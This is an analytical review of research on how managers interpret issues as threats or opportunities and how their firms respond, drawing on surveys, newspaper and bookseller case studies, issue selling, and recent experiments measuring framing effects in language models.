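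Chattopadhyay and his co-authors also compared a model in which a threat leads to the same action in any firm with one in which the firm's characteristics strengthen or weaken the response. According to *Managerial Reactions to Ambiguous Environmental Changes*, these characteristics were strategic orientation (a firm's usual way of competing) and resource slack (spare resources, such as cash or idle staff). In the typology Raymond Miles and Charles Snow published in 1978, "prospectors" keep looking for new products and markets, while "defenders" protect a narrow position by being efficient.

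For threats, the characteristics made the difference that the literature predicted. This complicates the idea that threats make firms rigid. Prospectors habitually launch products, so one that falls back on habit under threat may launch another, which an outsider could mistake for boldness. Slack matters because a firm with spare cash can buy the new technology, while a firm without any may only be able to cut costs. If a threat led firms without slack to make five cuts and an equal number of firms with plenty of slack to make one, the average would be three, which is not what either group did.

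The predictions about opportunities may have failed because the theory was weak. Its prediction about gains of control is only threat rigidity in reverse. Another possible reason is that a threat leaves managers less choice. A firm that is losing customers has to respond, but a firm that sees a promising market can enter it, study it or leave it alone, so firms that see similar opportunities may do very different things. Opportunities may still have effects that the theories don't predict.

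### Who takes part in a crisis

Ashmos and colleagues found that top executives at defense contractors took less part in decisions about crises than in decisions about opportunities. They did not study the decisions themselves.

"Crisis" and "threat" differ in more than strength. Billings, Milburn and Schaalman (1980) traced the perception of a crisis to the size of the possible loss, its probability and time pressure. Dutton and Jackson's definition of a threat does not include time pressure. A patent that expires in five years is a threat that leaves plenty of time for meetings, and the defense study does not show that executives would stay away from them.

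The finding could also fit two opposite shifts in authority. Threat rigidity predicts that control moves up the hierarchy, so fewer top executives would take part if the chief executive decided with only one or two others. But fewer would also take part if the firm handed the crisis to a plant manager or a task force, which would move control down. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask who made the decision as well as who took part.

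A firm's climate may well affect the size of the gap between crises and opportunities, as the study reported, but only a strong relationship would be detectable with 21 firms. If each firm counts as one case, the correlation between its climate and its gap must exceed about 0.43 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Ashmos and colleagues advise executives to make a special effort to maintain their capacity to process information in a crisis. This advice depends on more participants bringing more information. Including another executive is likely to add information if that executive runs the affected division, and less likely if they would only listen. The study shows who took part but not whether leaving people out made the decisions worse, which a firm would need to know before slowing its decisions to include more people.

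### From interpretation to performance

Seeing opportunities may help some firms perform better. Thomas, Clark and Gioia (1993), in *Strategic Sensemaking and Organizational Performance*, looked for this link in 156 hospitals. They used "sensemaking" to mean a sequence in which executives scan for information, interpret it and act. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the results of interpretation in the laboratory, with individuals, and few had studied its link to an organization's performance.

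They used path analysis, which estimates a separate coefficient for each step in a sequence. The indirect effect of an early step on the outcome is the product of the coefficients that link them. Suppose that hospitals whose executives are one standard deviation more inclined to see issues as positive and controllable make 0.3 standard deviations more changes to their services, and that hospitals that make one standard deviation more changes perform 0.2 standard deviations better. The indirect effect of interpretation on performance is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations.

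An effect of that size would be too small to detect by comparing interpretation directly with performance, because a correlation among 156 hospitals has to be about 0.16 to reach significance. Path analysis can still support the sequence, because each of its two steps exceeds 0.16. Because each step is stronger than the overall effect, interpretation can influence what hospitals do without much improving their results.

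But in path analysis, the researcher assumes the order of the steps. The same correlations would arise if hospitals that were already doing well could afford new services and their executives felt more in control as a result. A researcher can rule this out only with information about timing or a source of change outside the hospital.

### Environmental issues as opportunities

Comparing firms within a single industry works better, because they face many of the same regulations and prices. In a 2000 paper, Sanjay Sharma studied 99 firms in the Canadian oil and gas industry. He placed their environmental strategies on a scale from conformance (complying with regulations and following standard industry practice) to voluntary action that goes further. The more a firm's managers saw environmental issues as opportunities rather than threats, the more voluntary its strategy was.

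Sharma's finding may be consistent with the 2001 survey, in which opportunities did not have their predicted effects, because the two studies asked different questions. Chattopadhyay and his co-authors asked whether firms turned inwards or outwards, while Sharma asked whether they did more than they had to. A refinery that redesigns a process to produce less waste is acting both internally and voluntarily. Managers may well do more about opportunities without favoring internal or external action.

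Sharma also found that managers were more likely to see opportunities when the firm treated concern for the environment as part of its identity, and when they had discretionary slack, meaning time and money they could use as they wished. Either could lead to voluntary action on its own. A manager with a spare budget can pay for a cleaner process, whatever the manager calls the issue. Seeing an opportunity may be a by-product of having the money, or it may persuade the manager to spend the money on the environment instead of on something else. It is hard to tell which from a survey taken at one point in time.

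Kump (2021), in *When do threats mobilize managers for organizational change toward sustainability?*, gives reasons to doubt the conclusion some people have drawn from this result, that advocates should always present environmental issues as opportunities. Her conceptual paper borrows from the health belief model, which psychologists developed in the 1950s to explain why people do or don't take precautions against disease. She proposes that a threat will lead managers to change their firm if they believe that the firm is susceptible to it, that it is serious for the firm, and that the benefits of changing exceed the barriers, and if something external, such as an information campaign, prompts them to act.

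On this account, a manager who reads that the climate is under threat may do nothing because the company itself is not threatened. Kump cites Schaefer and colleagues (2020), who interviewed 26 managers of small and medium-sized firms and found that messages solely about protecting the environment appealed to only a minority. Schaefer and colleagues thought managers who care most about wealth and competitiveness would respond better to messages about risks to security. Kump also cites Pinkse and Gasbarro (2019), who found that firms' awareness of climate change and sense of vulnerability to it influenced whether they changed.

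Kump's model and Sharma's finding can both be right. The oil and gas managers who saw a threat may have seen a threat of regulation, and complying is a sensible response to that. Complying with a rule won't help a farmer who expects drought to ruin the harvest.

### Executives who see both

Sharma compares opportunity with threat, so executives who see a great deal of both don't clearly fit the comparison. Florian Plambeck and Klaus Weber studied such executives, using the European Union's enlargement in May 2004, when ten countries joined, as their case. For a German manufacturer, enlargement brought new customers and cheaper suppliers, but also new competitors that paid lower wages.

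Researchers on attitudes often measure ambivalence by asking separately how positive (P) and how negative (N) someone's view is and then calculating (P + N)/2 − |P − N|. The first term rises with the strength of both views, and the second subtracts the difference between them. On scales from 1 to 7, three executives might score as follows:

| Executive | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative | Ambivalence |
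|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees great promise and great danger | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sees mostly promise | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sees little of either | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A single scale from "threat" to "opportunity" would put both the first and third executives at the midpoint, although one is preoccupied with enlargement and the other is barely interested in it.

Plambeck and Weber (2009) studied how 104 organizations responded to the enlargement of the European Union. Organizations were more likely to act when their chief executives saw enlargement as both positive and negative, and their actions were broader in scope, newer to the firm and riskier. To explain this, Plambeck and Weber argued that ambivalent executives search more widely for a response and let more people take part. In a 2010 paper, they linked ambivalence to firms that pursued efficiency and innovation together, and to executives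 who felt they had moderate control over their environment.

The result fits neither threat rigidity nor prospect theory well, since both treat threat and opportunity as alternatives. It might also help explain the missing effects of opportunity in the 2001 survey. If seeing an opportunity matters mostly to executives who also see a threat, a statistical model that estimates only separate effects for the two will miss this.

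The finding is better supported than the explanation that it results from wider search. A chief executive whose firm already sold machines in Poland would have known about both the customers and the competitors there, and would also have had more reason to act. Exposure to enlargement would then have produced both the ambivalence and the action.

### Urgency and feasibility

The rival to the threat–opportunity approach is Dutton and Duncan's feasibility–urgency approach, in which executives ask whether an issue is urgent and whether resolving it is feasible before they act. An issue is urgent if ignoring it would have serious consequences, which executives judge partly from deadlines and from how visible the issue is. Resolving it is feasible if they think they understand what could be done and have the means to do it. A large change requires both urgency and feasibility. An urgent issue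 that seems impossible to resolve leads to coping, while an issue that would be easy to resolve but isn't urgent can be postponed.

Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa tested whether threat and opportunity or feasibility and urgency better predicted firms' reactions to the economic uncertainty of early 2003, around the start of the war in Iraq. Feasibility and urgency were better predictors of both what firms intended to do and what they did.

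This may be because issues that seemed more threatening also seemed more urgent but less feasible, while issues that seemed to offer more opportunity seemed more feasible but less urgent. For example, suppose that one point of urgency and one point of feasibility each add 0.4 to a firm's tendency to act, and that a threat adds half a point of urgency and removes half a point of feasibility. The threat then adds 0.2 through urgency and subtracts 0.2 through feasibility, so it doesn't predict whether the firm will act, even though urgency and feasibility both do.

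The same reasoning applies to opportunities, with the effects reversed. A committee can agree that a new technology is an excellent opportunity and still put off the decision for three meetings in a row. This would also make it hard to link opportunity labels to action in other surveys.

However, judgments of feasibility and urgency will usually predict a firm's response better than the label "threat" does, because they are closer to the decision. An executive who says that a response is urgent and feasible has almost said that the firm will respond, while "threat" describes the issue. The label may still influence those judgments, just as a person's opinion of cars may influence a plan to buy one, even though the plan predicts the purchase better.

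Julian and Ofori‐Dankwa then combined the questions from both approaches in a factor analysis, a method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found three groups, which they named favorability, urgency and influence. They took their framework from a theory of motivation in which people make an effort if they expect it to succeed, expect success to bring a result, and value that result. Favorability is close to valuing the result, and influence is close to expecting the effort to succeed.

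The three factors predicted better than threat and opportunity alone. That was likely, because the factors also drew on the feasibility and urgency items, which were the stronger predictors. Comparing the factors with feasibility and urgency alone would be a better test of whether the words "threat" and "opportunity" improve the predictions.

### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

In many of these surveys, the same person reports both the interpretation and the action. A cheerful chief executive may rate every issue as an opportunity and also describe every project as bold. If each answer correlates at 0.5 with the executive's general cheerfulness, and the two answers have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is statistically significant in a sample of 99 firms. Asking one executive about the issue and taking the actions from company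 records would remove this problem. Careless answers can have the opposite effect and weaken a real relationship.

Past action can also affect how executives interpret an issue. A chief executive who opened a factory in Hungary in 2003 has good reason to tell a researcher in 2005 that EU enlargement was an opportunity, and may sincerely remember thinking so. Researchers can avoid this by asking before the firm acts, but the executive may already have a plan by then and describe the issue to match it.

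Rigidity may also cause a threat rather than result from it. *Managerial autism* (Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues) studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the global financial crisis. The stresses inside these firms were largely independent of outside events, and rigidity appeared to be both a cause and a consequence of crisis. The paper's examples came from performance management, where unresponsive managers were likely to create additional stress. A single survey of such a firm would find both a threat and a rigid response, and a researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the threat came first.

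Firms whose executives see threats may simply face worse conditions. Suppose 100 firms have falling demand and 100 have rising demand. In the first group, 80 executives see a threat and 20 an opportunity, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the firms with falling demand cut costs and 30 per cent of the others do, regardless of what their executives see. Then 62 of the 100 firms whose executives see a threat cut costs (56 + 6), against 38 of the 100 whose executives see an opportunity (14 + 24). A survey would show a 24-point difference even though the executives' interpretations had no effect on cost cutting.

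Studying a single event makes firms only partly comparable. Every German firm faced the 2004 EU enlargement, but a haulage company near the Czech border faced different competitors from a software company in Hamburg. Researchers can adjust for size, industry and past profits, but executives know things about their customers that databases don't record. This knowledge affects both how they label the issue and how they respond to it, so adjustment can reduce the confounding but not remove it.

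Surveys also miss firms that no longer exist. A company that did nothing about a serious threat and went bankrupt can't return a questionnaire, so the replies overrepresent firms whose inaction was harmless.

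## Case studies of firms facing disruptive technology

A questionnaire records what an executive thinks on one day, often after the firm has already acted. A researcher who interviews people throughout a firm, reads its internal papers and sits in on its meetings is more likely to learn whether managers became alarmed before or after they invested, and how they used the money. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, used these methods to study eight newspapers facing digital publishing. His paper, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), is probably the best-known case study of threat and opportunity.

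Digital publishing was a discontinuous change, meaning it undermined the way established firms made their money. Newspapers in the 1990s earned much of their income from advertising, including the classified pages where people sold cars and rented out flats. A website could carry those notices more cheaply, let readers search them, and reach people far outside the area where the paper was sold. Managers could therefore label the internet either a threat or an opportunity.

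Gilbert conducted 62 interviews, collected internal documents and observed meetings, then coded people's statements as expressing a threat or an opportunity. "If we don't put our classifieds online, somebody else will" would count as a threat, and "The web will bring us readers we could never deliver to" as an opportunity. This method avoids one problem with questionnaires, since people didn't have to choose between two words supplied by a researcher. But people in budget meetings are usually trying to persuade someone, and a manager who wants money for a website may stress the danger without feeling threatened. The coded statements therefore reflect both what managers perceived and how they argued.

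### Why money followed a sense of threat

Gilbert divided inertia, the failure of established firms to change, into resource rigidity (where money and attention go) and routine rigidity (how people use them). A newspaper shows resource rigidity if it refuses to pay for a website, and routine rigidity if it pays for one but fills it with yesterday's printed stories.

Where managers saw no threat, proposals for digital ventures stalled without funding. This is common in established firms. Clayton Christensen and Joseph Bower argued in 1996 that firms direct money to the projects their existing customers want. In 1995, few newspaper readers or advertisers were asking for a website, while printing plant managers could show roughly what a new press would earn.

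A website could also take business from the printed paper. Suppose each online notice brings in $20, and one in four replaces a printed notice that would have brought in $100. The newspaper then loses an average of $5 per online notice (20 − 0.25 × 100). If its managers come to believe that a rival website will soon take those advertisers anyway, they will count the printed notices as lost whatever the newspaper does. By that reckoning, each online notice adds the full $20, and the same proposal makes money.

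A sense of threat could therefore lead managers to release money by changing what they expect to happen if they do nothing. Prospect theory suggests another explanation, that managers who see the decline of print as a certain loss may become more willing to gamble on the internet. Gilbert's evidence fits both explanations. But if managers released the money because their forecast had changed, a memo labeling the internet a threat might not persuade them unless it also gave them a reason to expect advertisers to leave.

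In *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, Gilbert (2006) followed one newspaper organization over time and described the same sequence. Organizations typically don't respond to the opportunities that come with discontinuous change until they perceive them as a threat. "Residual fit" helps explain the delay, since the old business still suits its market well enough to make money and nobody has to act yet.

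### How the same threat tied the venture to print

In the 2005 study, a strong sense of threat led the newspaper to fund its digital venture but also to tighten control over it. Authority over the venture moved up to senior managers, people experimented less, and the venture depended on the printed paper's staff, content and habits. Threat rigidity predicts these three changes, and prospect theory predicts the funding. Under Gilbert's distinction, the two theories can both be right about the same newspaper because they concern different kinds of inertia.

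Managers who think the newspaper's survival depends on its website will probably want to supervise it themselves. They may commit a large sum to a single plan, which leaves little room for trying things out. They will probably also use their existing staff, including an advertising team that earns commission on printed notices. A salesperson who can sell a $100 printed notice has little reason to push a $20 online one. The likely result is a website that looks like the printed paper, with its advertising sold as an extra.

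Routine rigidity can therefore exist alongside a very large budget, and a researcher who measured only spending would have called these newspapers flexible. Similarly, experiments in which participants decide whether a company should innovate measure resource rigidity at most, since a participant who votes for the innovation never decides who will run it.

### Two views inside one company

Gilbert found that newspapers avoided the problem when they put the digital venture in a separate unit. People in the unit could see digital publishing as an opportunity and develop their own ways of working, while the parent company kept funding the unit because it still saw digital publishing as a threat.

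The two groups could disagree because they had different things to lose. A publisher responsible for the printed paper compares the internet with what print earns today, so it looks like a loss. The head of a new unit starts with no income, so every advertisement sold is a gain. The unit can also hire its own sales staff, who have no printed notices to sell and may approach businesses that have never advertised in a newspaper.

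In the 2006 study, Gilbert concluded that the competing frames of threat and opportunity can coexist in a firm that creates distinct subunits, because the structure reduces the need to integrate them. The executives who oversee both parts still have to hold both views. They must be worried enough to keep funding the separate unit but willing to leave it alone, which is hard when they are worried. If print advertising recovers for a year, they may also lose their reason for funding it. Because the study describes one organization, it can show that this arrangement is possible, but not how often it lasts.

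The staff of a separate unit have different bosses and jobs as well as a different description of the internet, and their optimism may come from the bosses and jobs. An executive who only describes the internet to the board as a threat and to the new unit as an opportunity might therefore not produce the same optimism.

### Booksellers and mobile operators

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's study with data that followed companies over time. The cases came from German book retailing and the European mobile telecom industry, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest from Graf-Vlachy's business school, ESCP. König had already examined how booksellers reacted to online retailing in his dissertation, *Cognitive Framing and Incumbent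 Inertia in Response to Technological Discontinuities*.

The researchers first tested whether Gilbert's account also held in other industries and found important anomalies. They then revised the account. Instead of placing each firm on a single scale from threat to opportunity, they asked separately whether its decision makers expected a gain or a loss and how much control they thought they had.

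The digest describes Gilbert's position as a strong one, in which perceiving a threat is both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity. A few cases can do serious damage to a claim like that. One firm that invests without feeling threatened shows that a threat isn't necessary, and one that feels threatened and doesn't invest shows that it isn't sufficient. The revised theory contains exceptions of both kinds:

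| What decision makers perceive | Gilbert's account | König and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent loss, little control | Releases money | Doesn't release money, and routines can harden too |
| Imminent loss, moderate control | Releases money | Releases money |
| Imminent loss, strong control | Releases money | Doesn't release money |
| Gain, strong control, highly relevant issue | Doesn't release money | Releases money |
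| Gain, less control or less relevance | Doesn't release money | Left open |

The two forms of rigidity are also connected differently in the first row. At Gilbert's newspapers, a threat relaxed resource rigidity but worsened routine rigidity. König and colleagues found that a prospective loss combined with low control can worsen resource rigidity, which in turn worsens routine rigidity. For example, a bookseller that won't pay for an online department may give web orders to its telephone-order staff, who will process them the same way as telephone orders. A separate unit would be little help to this bookseller, because it has no money to put into one.

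They did support Gilbert on separation and added a reason it works. A separate unit develops its own identity, which gives its members a sense of gain and control. ESCP adds that a spirit of autonomy and freedom in the unit encourages people to experiment. In these cases, the organization's structure shaped how people saw the change, so a manager who wants staff to see an opportunity may do better to reorganize their work than to change how the announcement is worded.

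FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* and records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair. Differences between the industries could explain some of the disagreement. German publishers set the retail price of new books, so Amazon couldn't win customers there by discounting as it did in the United States. German booksellers had better reasons to feel in control than newspaper managers who were losing classified advertising. If that is the explanation, Gilbert may have been right about newspapers and wrong only in expecting other industries to behave the same way.

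### Why moderate control might matter

It seems odd that managers who expect a loss would invest at moderate levels of control but not at high ones. A simple calculation can produce the same pattern. Suppose a threatened product line earns 100 million a year and defending it would cost 20 million a year. Three managers have different ideas of what the defense would achieve:

| Manager's sense of control | Chance of keeping the line without investing | Chance with investing | Value of investing |
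|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 15% | 10 million |
| Moderate | 30% | 80% | 50 million |
| High | 90% | 100% | 10 million |

Only the second manager should pay. The first thinks the money would be wasted, and the third thinks the firm will keep its customers anyway.

Now suppose that the technology offers a new market worth 100 million a year, which the firm can enter only by spending the 20 million. A manager who doesn't invest gets nothing, however capable the firm is, so a sense of control can't make the investment unnecessary the way it did for the third manager earlier. If the managers expect the same chances of success as in the table, investing is worth 15 million to the first, 80 million to the second and 100 million to the third. Only the last two values exceed the 20 million cost, so only those managers should invest. This would explain why a strong sense of control goes with investment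 when managers expect a gain but not when they expect a loss.

König and colleagues derived their pattern from cases, and managers may have followed it for other reasons, such as complacency or despair. But the calculation suggests that the pattern doesn't require managers to be irrational. By the same calculation, evidence that a defense could work would change the first manager's mind, and evidence that customers really are leaving would change the third's, but the word "threat" provides neither kind of evidence.

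### What follows for a single label

Gilbert's account roughly supports a department head's belief that the word "threat" always gets a budget approved. On the revised account, whether it works depends on how much control the committee thinks it has. If 30 of 100 committees feel little control, 40 moderate control and 30 strong control, seeing an imminent loss releases money only in the 40 with moderate control. A department head who has always worked with one of those 40 will believe the word always works, while a colleague who has dealt with one of the other 60 will believe it doesn't.

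Calling an issue an opportunity does not reliably attract investment either. A sense of gain led firms to invest in the cases where decision makers strongly felt in control and thought the issue especially relevant. An optimistic memo about a side issue, or about a market the firm doesn't know how to enter, would not meet both conditions.

The two accounts' predictions differ most for the most typical threats and opportunities. If a label leads managers to assume the outcome and degree of control they usually associate with it, and the issue seems important enough, the "threat" memo falls in the first row of the table of cases and the "opportunity" memo in the fourth. Gilbert's account then predicts that the "threat" memo will release money and the "opportunity" memo won't, while the revised account predicts the reverse. Under the revised account, a writer who wants to raise money with a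 threat would have to describe a loss that is close but that the firm can still do something about. For example, the memo could report that half the customers on short contracts have asked about the rival's product and that the firm could match it within a year.

ESCP advises managers to talk about either losses or gains to build commitment to the new technology, while also managing how much control people feel. This advice goes somewhat further than the evidence. The case studies show how managers' perceptions were related to investment, but they do not show how easily a speech or memo could have changed those perceptions. A bookseller's sense of control probably depended on its cash, staff and share of the local market, which a speech or memo would not change.

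### Barnes & Noble and Borders

A comparison of two American booksellers is closer to a study of labels, because the researchers analyzed what the chief executives said. IESE Insight's *How did Barnes & Noble survive the threat of Amazon?*, written by one of the researchers, covers 1996 to 2011. Both firms saw Amazon as a major threat, but Barnes & Noble's chief executive consistently presented the internet as an opportunity for more than a decade, in letters to shareholders, press releases, interviews and speeches. Borders described online sales as an add-on to its shops and eventually outsourced them to Amazon. Borders was no longer profitable by 2007 and declared bankruptcy in 2011.

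The researchers found that effective descriptions of the opportunity were enthusiastic, explained concretely how the new business would work, focused on the long term and included employees, partners and customers. A one-word label has almost none of these qualities. Barnes & Noble also backed its words with actions, such as merging its inventory systems and tying staff incentives to both online and shop sales. If the words and actions always came together, we can't tell from the comparison how much effect the words had.

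IESE Insight attributes Barnes & Noble's survival partly to how quickly it integrated online sales with its shops, while Borders treated online sales as a separate side project. This seems to contradict Gilbert, who favored separation, but Barnes & Noble also tried separation, with its online business listed as a separate company from 1999 to 2004. Borders may have separated its online business without meeting Gilbert's other condition, a parent company worried enough to keep funding it.

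Comparing two firms can't show whether their chief executives' language caused the difference in results, because Borders and Barnes & Noble also differed in their locations, debts and managers. Growing online sales make it easy for a chief executive to write enthusiastic letters about the internet, so the enthusiasm may have followed the results.

### Fear inside threatened firms

Most of this research treats a threat as a judgment by the people who control the money, but the word "threat" may also frighten the staff who have to carry out the change. *Turning Fear Into a Weapon for Change in Response to Threats* (2025) examines how nine firms in China, chosen to be diverse, manage negative emotions and organizational change when they face an external threat. It proposes what its subtitle calls "A Partnership Approach".

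It examines a stage that threat-rigidity theory tends to leave out, after people have heard about the threat. If a firm can manage its employees' fear and use it to drive change, the result of the threat also depends on what managers do at that stage. In the running example, engineers who read that a new technology threatens the old product line may start looking for other jobs. They may respond differently if managers use the same announcement to explain which jobs will continue and ask the engineers to help design the replacement. This would also give the engineers a greater sense of control, which König and colleagues would expect to produce the difference.

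All nine firms faced threats, so the study can't show whether fear works better than enthusiasm would have. It is much more relevant to how to handle a threat than to whether to call an issue a threat in the first place. Diverse cases can show whether a practice can work in dissimilar firms, but not how often it works.

### What interviews and a few cases cannot establish

People interviewed about a decision years later, like executives who answer surveys, may remember it differently because they know how it turned out. Gilbert had documents from the time and observations of meetings, which reduce this problem but don't remove it. Managers rarely write down private worries, and unsubmitted proposals leave no record.

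Researchers also have to decide which statements count as threat statements, and they may already know whether the firm invested. Having two people code the statements separately helps, but some of their agreement can be due to chance. If 80 per cent of the statements are about threats, two coders who assign the codes at random in those proportions will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement of 84 per cent would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

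Timing can also mislead. In the late 1990s, investors were pouring money into internet companies, newspaper managers read about this every day, and raising money for a website was easy. Both alarm and spending would have risen over those years even if neither had caused the other. A study that follows firms through a boom can therefore find that managers at every firm saw a threat before the firm invested, without showing that the threat was the reason.

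Even if all eight newspapers fit the pattern, many others might not. If the pattern failed in 31 per cent of all newspapers, a random sample of eight would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. Gilbert's newspapers were not a random sample, and case researchers generally choose firms because they expect to learn something from them. They can describe how a threat led to tighter control at a particular newspaper in more detail than a survey can, but they can't say what share of newspapers would respond that way.

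The case studies cover technologies that transformed their industries. They leave out firms that spent heavily on the many technologies that worried managers but came to nothing. When newspapers and booksellers released money for the internet, they seemed to be overcoming inertia. If a firm had released as much for a technology that customers never wanted, its managers would seem to have panicked, and a manager who withheld the money would seem sensible.

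## When someone else supplies the label: staff and AI drafters

Gilbert's newspaper managers may have stressed the danger of the internet because they wanted money for a website. An executive who listens to such a manager is getting a diagnosis from someone with a stake in the decision, and the writer of a memo often has one too.

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford named this activity "issue selling" in *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993). It covers what people do to draw others' attention to events, developments and trends that could affect an organization's performance, and to influence how others understand them. The sellers are often middle managers, who may notice a change before top managers do but can't approve a large budget. In Dutton and Ashford's view, no issue is strategic in itself, so an employee can make one strategic by persuading top managers that it matters.

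### What sellers think works

In 2001, Dutton, Ashford, Regina O'Neill and Katherine Lawrence published *Moves that Matter*, a study of how managers sell issues. They collected 82 accounts of issue selling from 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*.

The managers thought success depended on how they packaged an issue, whom they involved and when they raised it. They also relied on knowing who mattered to the decision, how people at their hospital expected a proposal to be made, and what the hospital was trying to achieve. A threat or opportunity label is only one part of the packaging. A manager who chooses the best label but raises the issue the week after a budget freeze will probably still fail.

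The researchers described these accounts as managers' implicit theories, which is fair because the accounts show what managers believe about why proposals succeed or fail. A manager whose proposal failed may prefer to blame the timing, and one whose proposal succeeded may credit the presentation when the executives already wanted to do it. Testing whether the packaging mattered would require presenting the same proposal in different ways to two similar groups of executives.

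Andersson and Bateman (2000), in *Individual Environmental Initiative*, studied 132 environmental champions, people who try to turn an environmental issue into a company program, in American businesses. They used surveys and interviews to compare successful attempts with unsuccessful ones. This is better than studying successes alone, because a tactic that is equally common among failures can't explain success. The framing they examined included whether the champion presented the issue as an opportunity or a threat, how urgent it seemed and how wide an area it affected.

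Successful champions scanned their surroundings more, framed and presented issues in particular ways, and used several tactics to influence people. Because they did all of these things together, the study can't show how much of their success was due to framing. Someone who scans more may also find better issues, which would be easier to sell however they were framed. The champions also selected themselves for the study, and people who tried once and gave up may not think of themselves as champions.

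For some tactics, success also depended on the strength of the company's environmental paradigm, the values and beliefs about the environment that its members shared. The best label may therefore vary by company, since a description that works at a company proud of its environmental record might fail at one that regards the environment as a cost. Sharma's finding about the identity of oil and gas firms is consistent with this.

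Sellers who want to appeal to any company often make a business case, arguing that solving a social or environmental problem will also pay. This is about the closest thing issue selling has to a standard "opportunity" label. *The Business Case for Sustainability* (2024) surveys the effects of making a business case and concludes that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for sustainable innovation. It sometimes helps, but fixating on it can get in the way. For example, a champion who has promised a quick financial return may have to drop a useful project that will take ten years to pay for itself.

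*Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed people at a high-tech manufacturer for six years as they tried to bring environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their tactics changed a lot as they learned from earlier attempts and built up shared assets to use in later ones. The study concludes that sellers get attention when they act in ways that fit the schemas their audience already holds. If so, the most effective description of an issue depends on who reads it, and sellers can take years to find it.

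### Issues that nobody tries to sell

Managers also decide whether to raise an issue at all. In *Reading the Wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues studied what middle managers consider when making this decision. The managers most often named top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs that the time was right. Fear of negative consequences discouraged them.

Executives therefore receive labels only for issues that someone was willing to raise. Suppose a department faces ten opportunities and ten threats, and its managers report eight of the opportunities but only four of the threats because bad news reflects poorly on them. Two thirds of the issues that reach the executives will be opportunities, even if every label is accurate.

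Ambiguity can give issue sellers more freedom. *Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (2025) describes a tension for employees who push climate issues inside their firm. Organizational support gives them resources to act, while ambiguity about the issue gives them opportunities. A firm that has already done a lot about climate change may have a budget for it, but probably also has a settled view of what climate change means for the business. An activist, like any drafter, has the most freedom when writing the firm's first paper on an issue.

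### Which label a language model chooses

An employee can now ask an AI system, usually one built on a large language model, to write that first paper. The model chooses a label for the issue or takes one from the employee's instructions. It may then slant its summary of the evidence towards one side. The executives may adopt the draft's view of the issue, which can influence their decision.

There is little direct evidence on choosing a label. In the closest experiment, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave AI models the wording and recorded their decisions. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the last both with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

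Payne wrote seven scenarios, one of them a French translation of another. Each had a gain version, a loss version and three options with the same average payoff. The safe option offered half a point for certain, the middle option offered an even chance of one point, and the riskiest option offered a one-in-four chance of two points. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table gives the safe option's share of all the models' answers.

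| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version | Does "threat" in one version replace "opportunity" in the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% | No |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% | No |
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% | No |
| Naval crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% | Yes |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% | Yes |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% | Yes |

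The merger scenario looks most like a strategic issue, and its wording made little difference. But it is a poor test of labels because both versions contain the word "opportunity". The loss version describes a company that is losing market share and calls the merger an opportunity to stop the decline. The two versions of the championship game scenario describe different situations, since the team is 15 points behind in the loss version and tied in the gain version. A coach who is 15 points behind with two minutes left should take more risk regardless of the label.

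The geopolitical scenarios come closer to changing only the label. In each, both versions begin with the same account of what a rival state has done. One version then says that the reader's state is under threat, and the other says that it has an opportunity to strengthen its position. In the naval crisis and the border dispute, models took more risk after reading about a threat, as prospect theory predicts. Xie and Wang, by contrast, found that people took more risk after reading opportunity wording. In the trade dispute, where the stakes were commercial, models took slightly more risk after reading about an opportunity.

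Payne suggests that business language makes models cautious whatever the frame, but the average hides differences between models. No model chose the riskiest option in the merger, so differences in average risk scores show how much more or less often a model chose the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning chose it 24 percentage points less often in the loss version than in the gain version, and GPT-4o 20 points less often. Gemini chose it 12 points more often, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A company normally drafts its strategy papers with one model and will get that model's tendencies, which may differ a lot from the average.

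Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the problem in mathematical notation without a story. They almost always said that the options were equally good, and the framing effect disappeared. This may not show that asking for the arithmetic removes the bias, because in the worked answers he reproduces, o3 assumes a linear value function, which makes a decision maker indifferent between options with the same average. The approach would also be hard to apply to a strategy paper, since executives don't usually know their own value function and the paper can't be written entirely in notation.

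Wang and Zhang's *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found a much larger effect of wording in 82 models from 11 families. In each prompt, every living person had to choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B die if too few others choose it. When the prompt stated this directly, models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials. When it instead stated that people who choose B die if most people choose A, and that everyone survives if most choose B, models chose B in 68.8 per cent.

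Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, and they nearly are. The main difference is that the first version states that A is safe, while the second leaves the reader to work this out. Mismatched descriptions like these account for part of the framing effect in people, so some of the 64.5-point gap may come from this omission. The result is still a warning, because a drafter can leave out a fact as easily as choose a word, but it doesn't measure what a label does.

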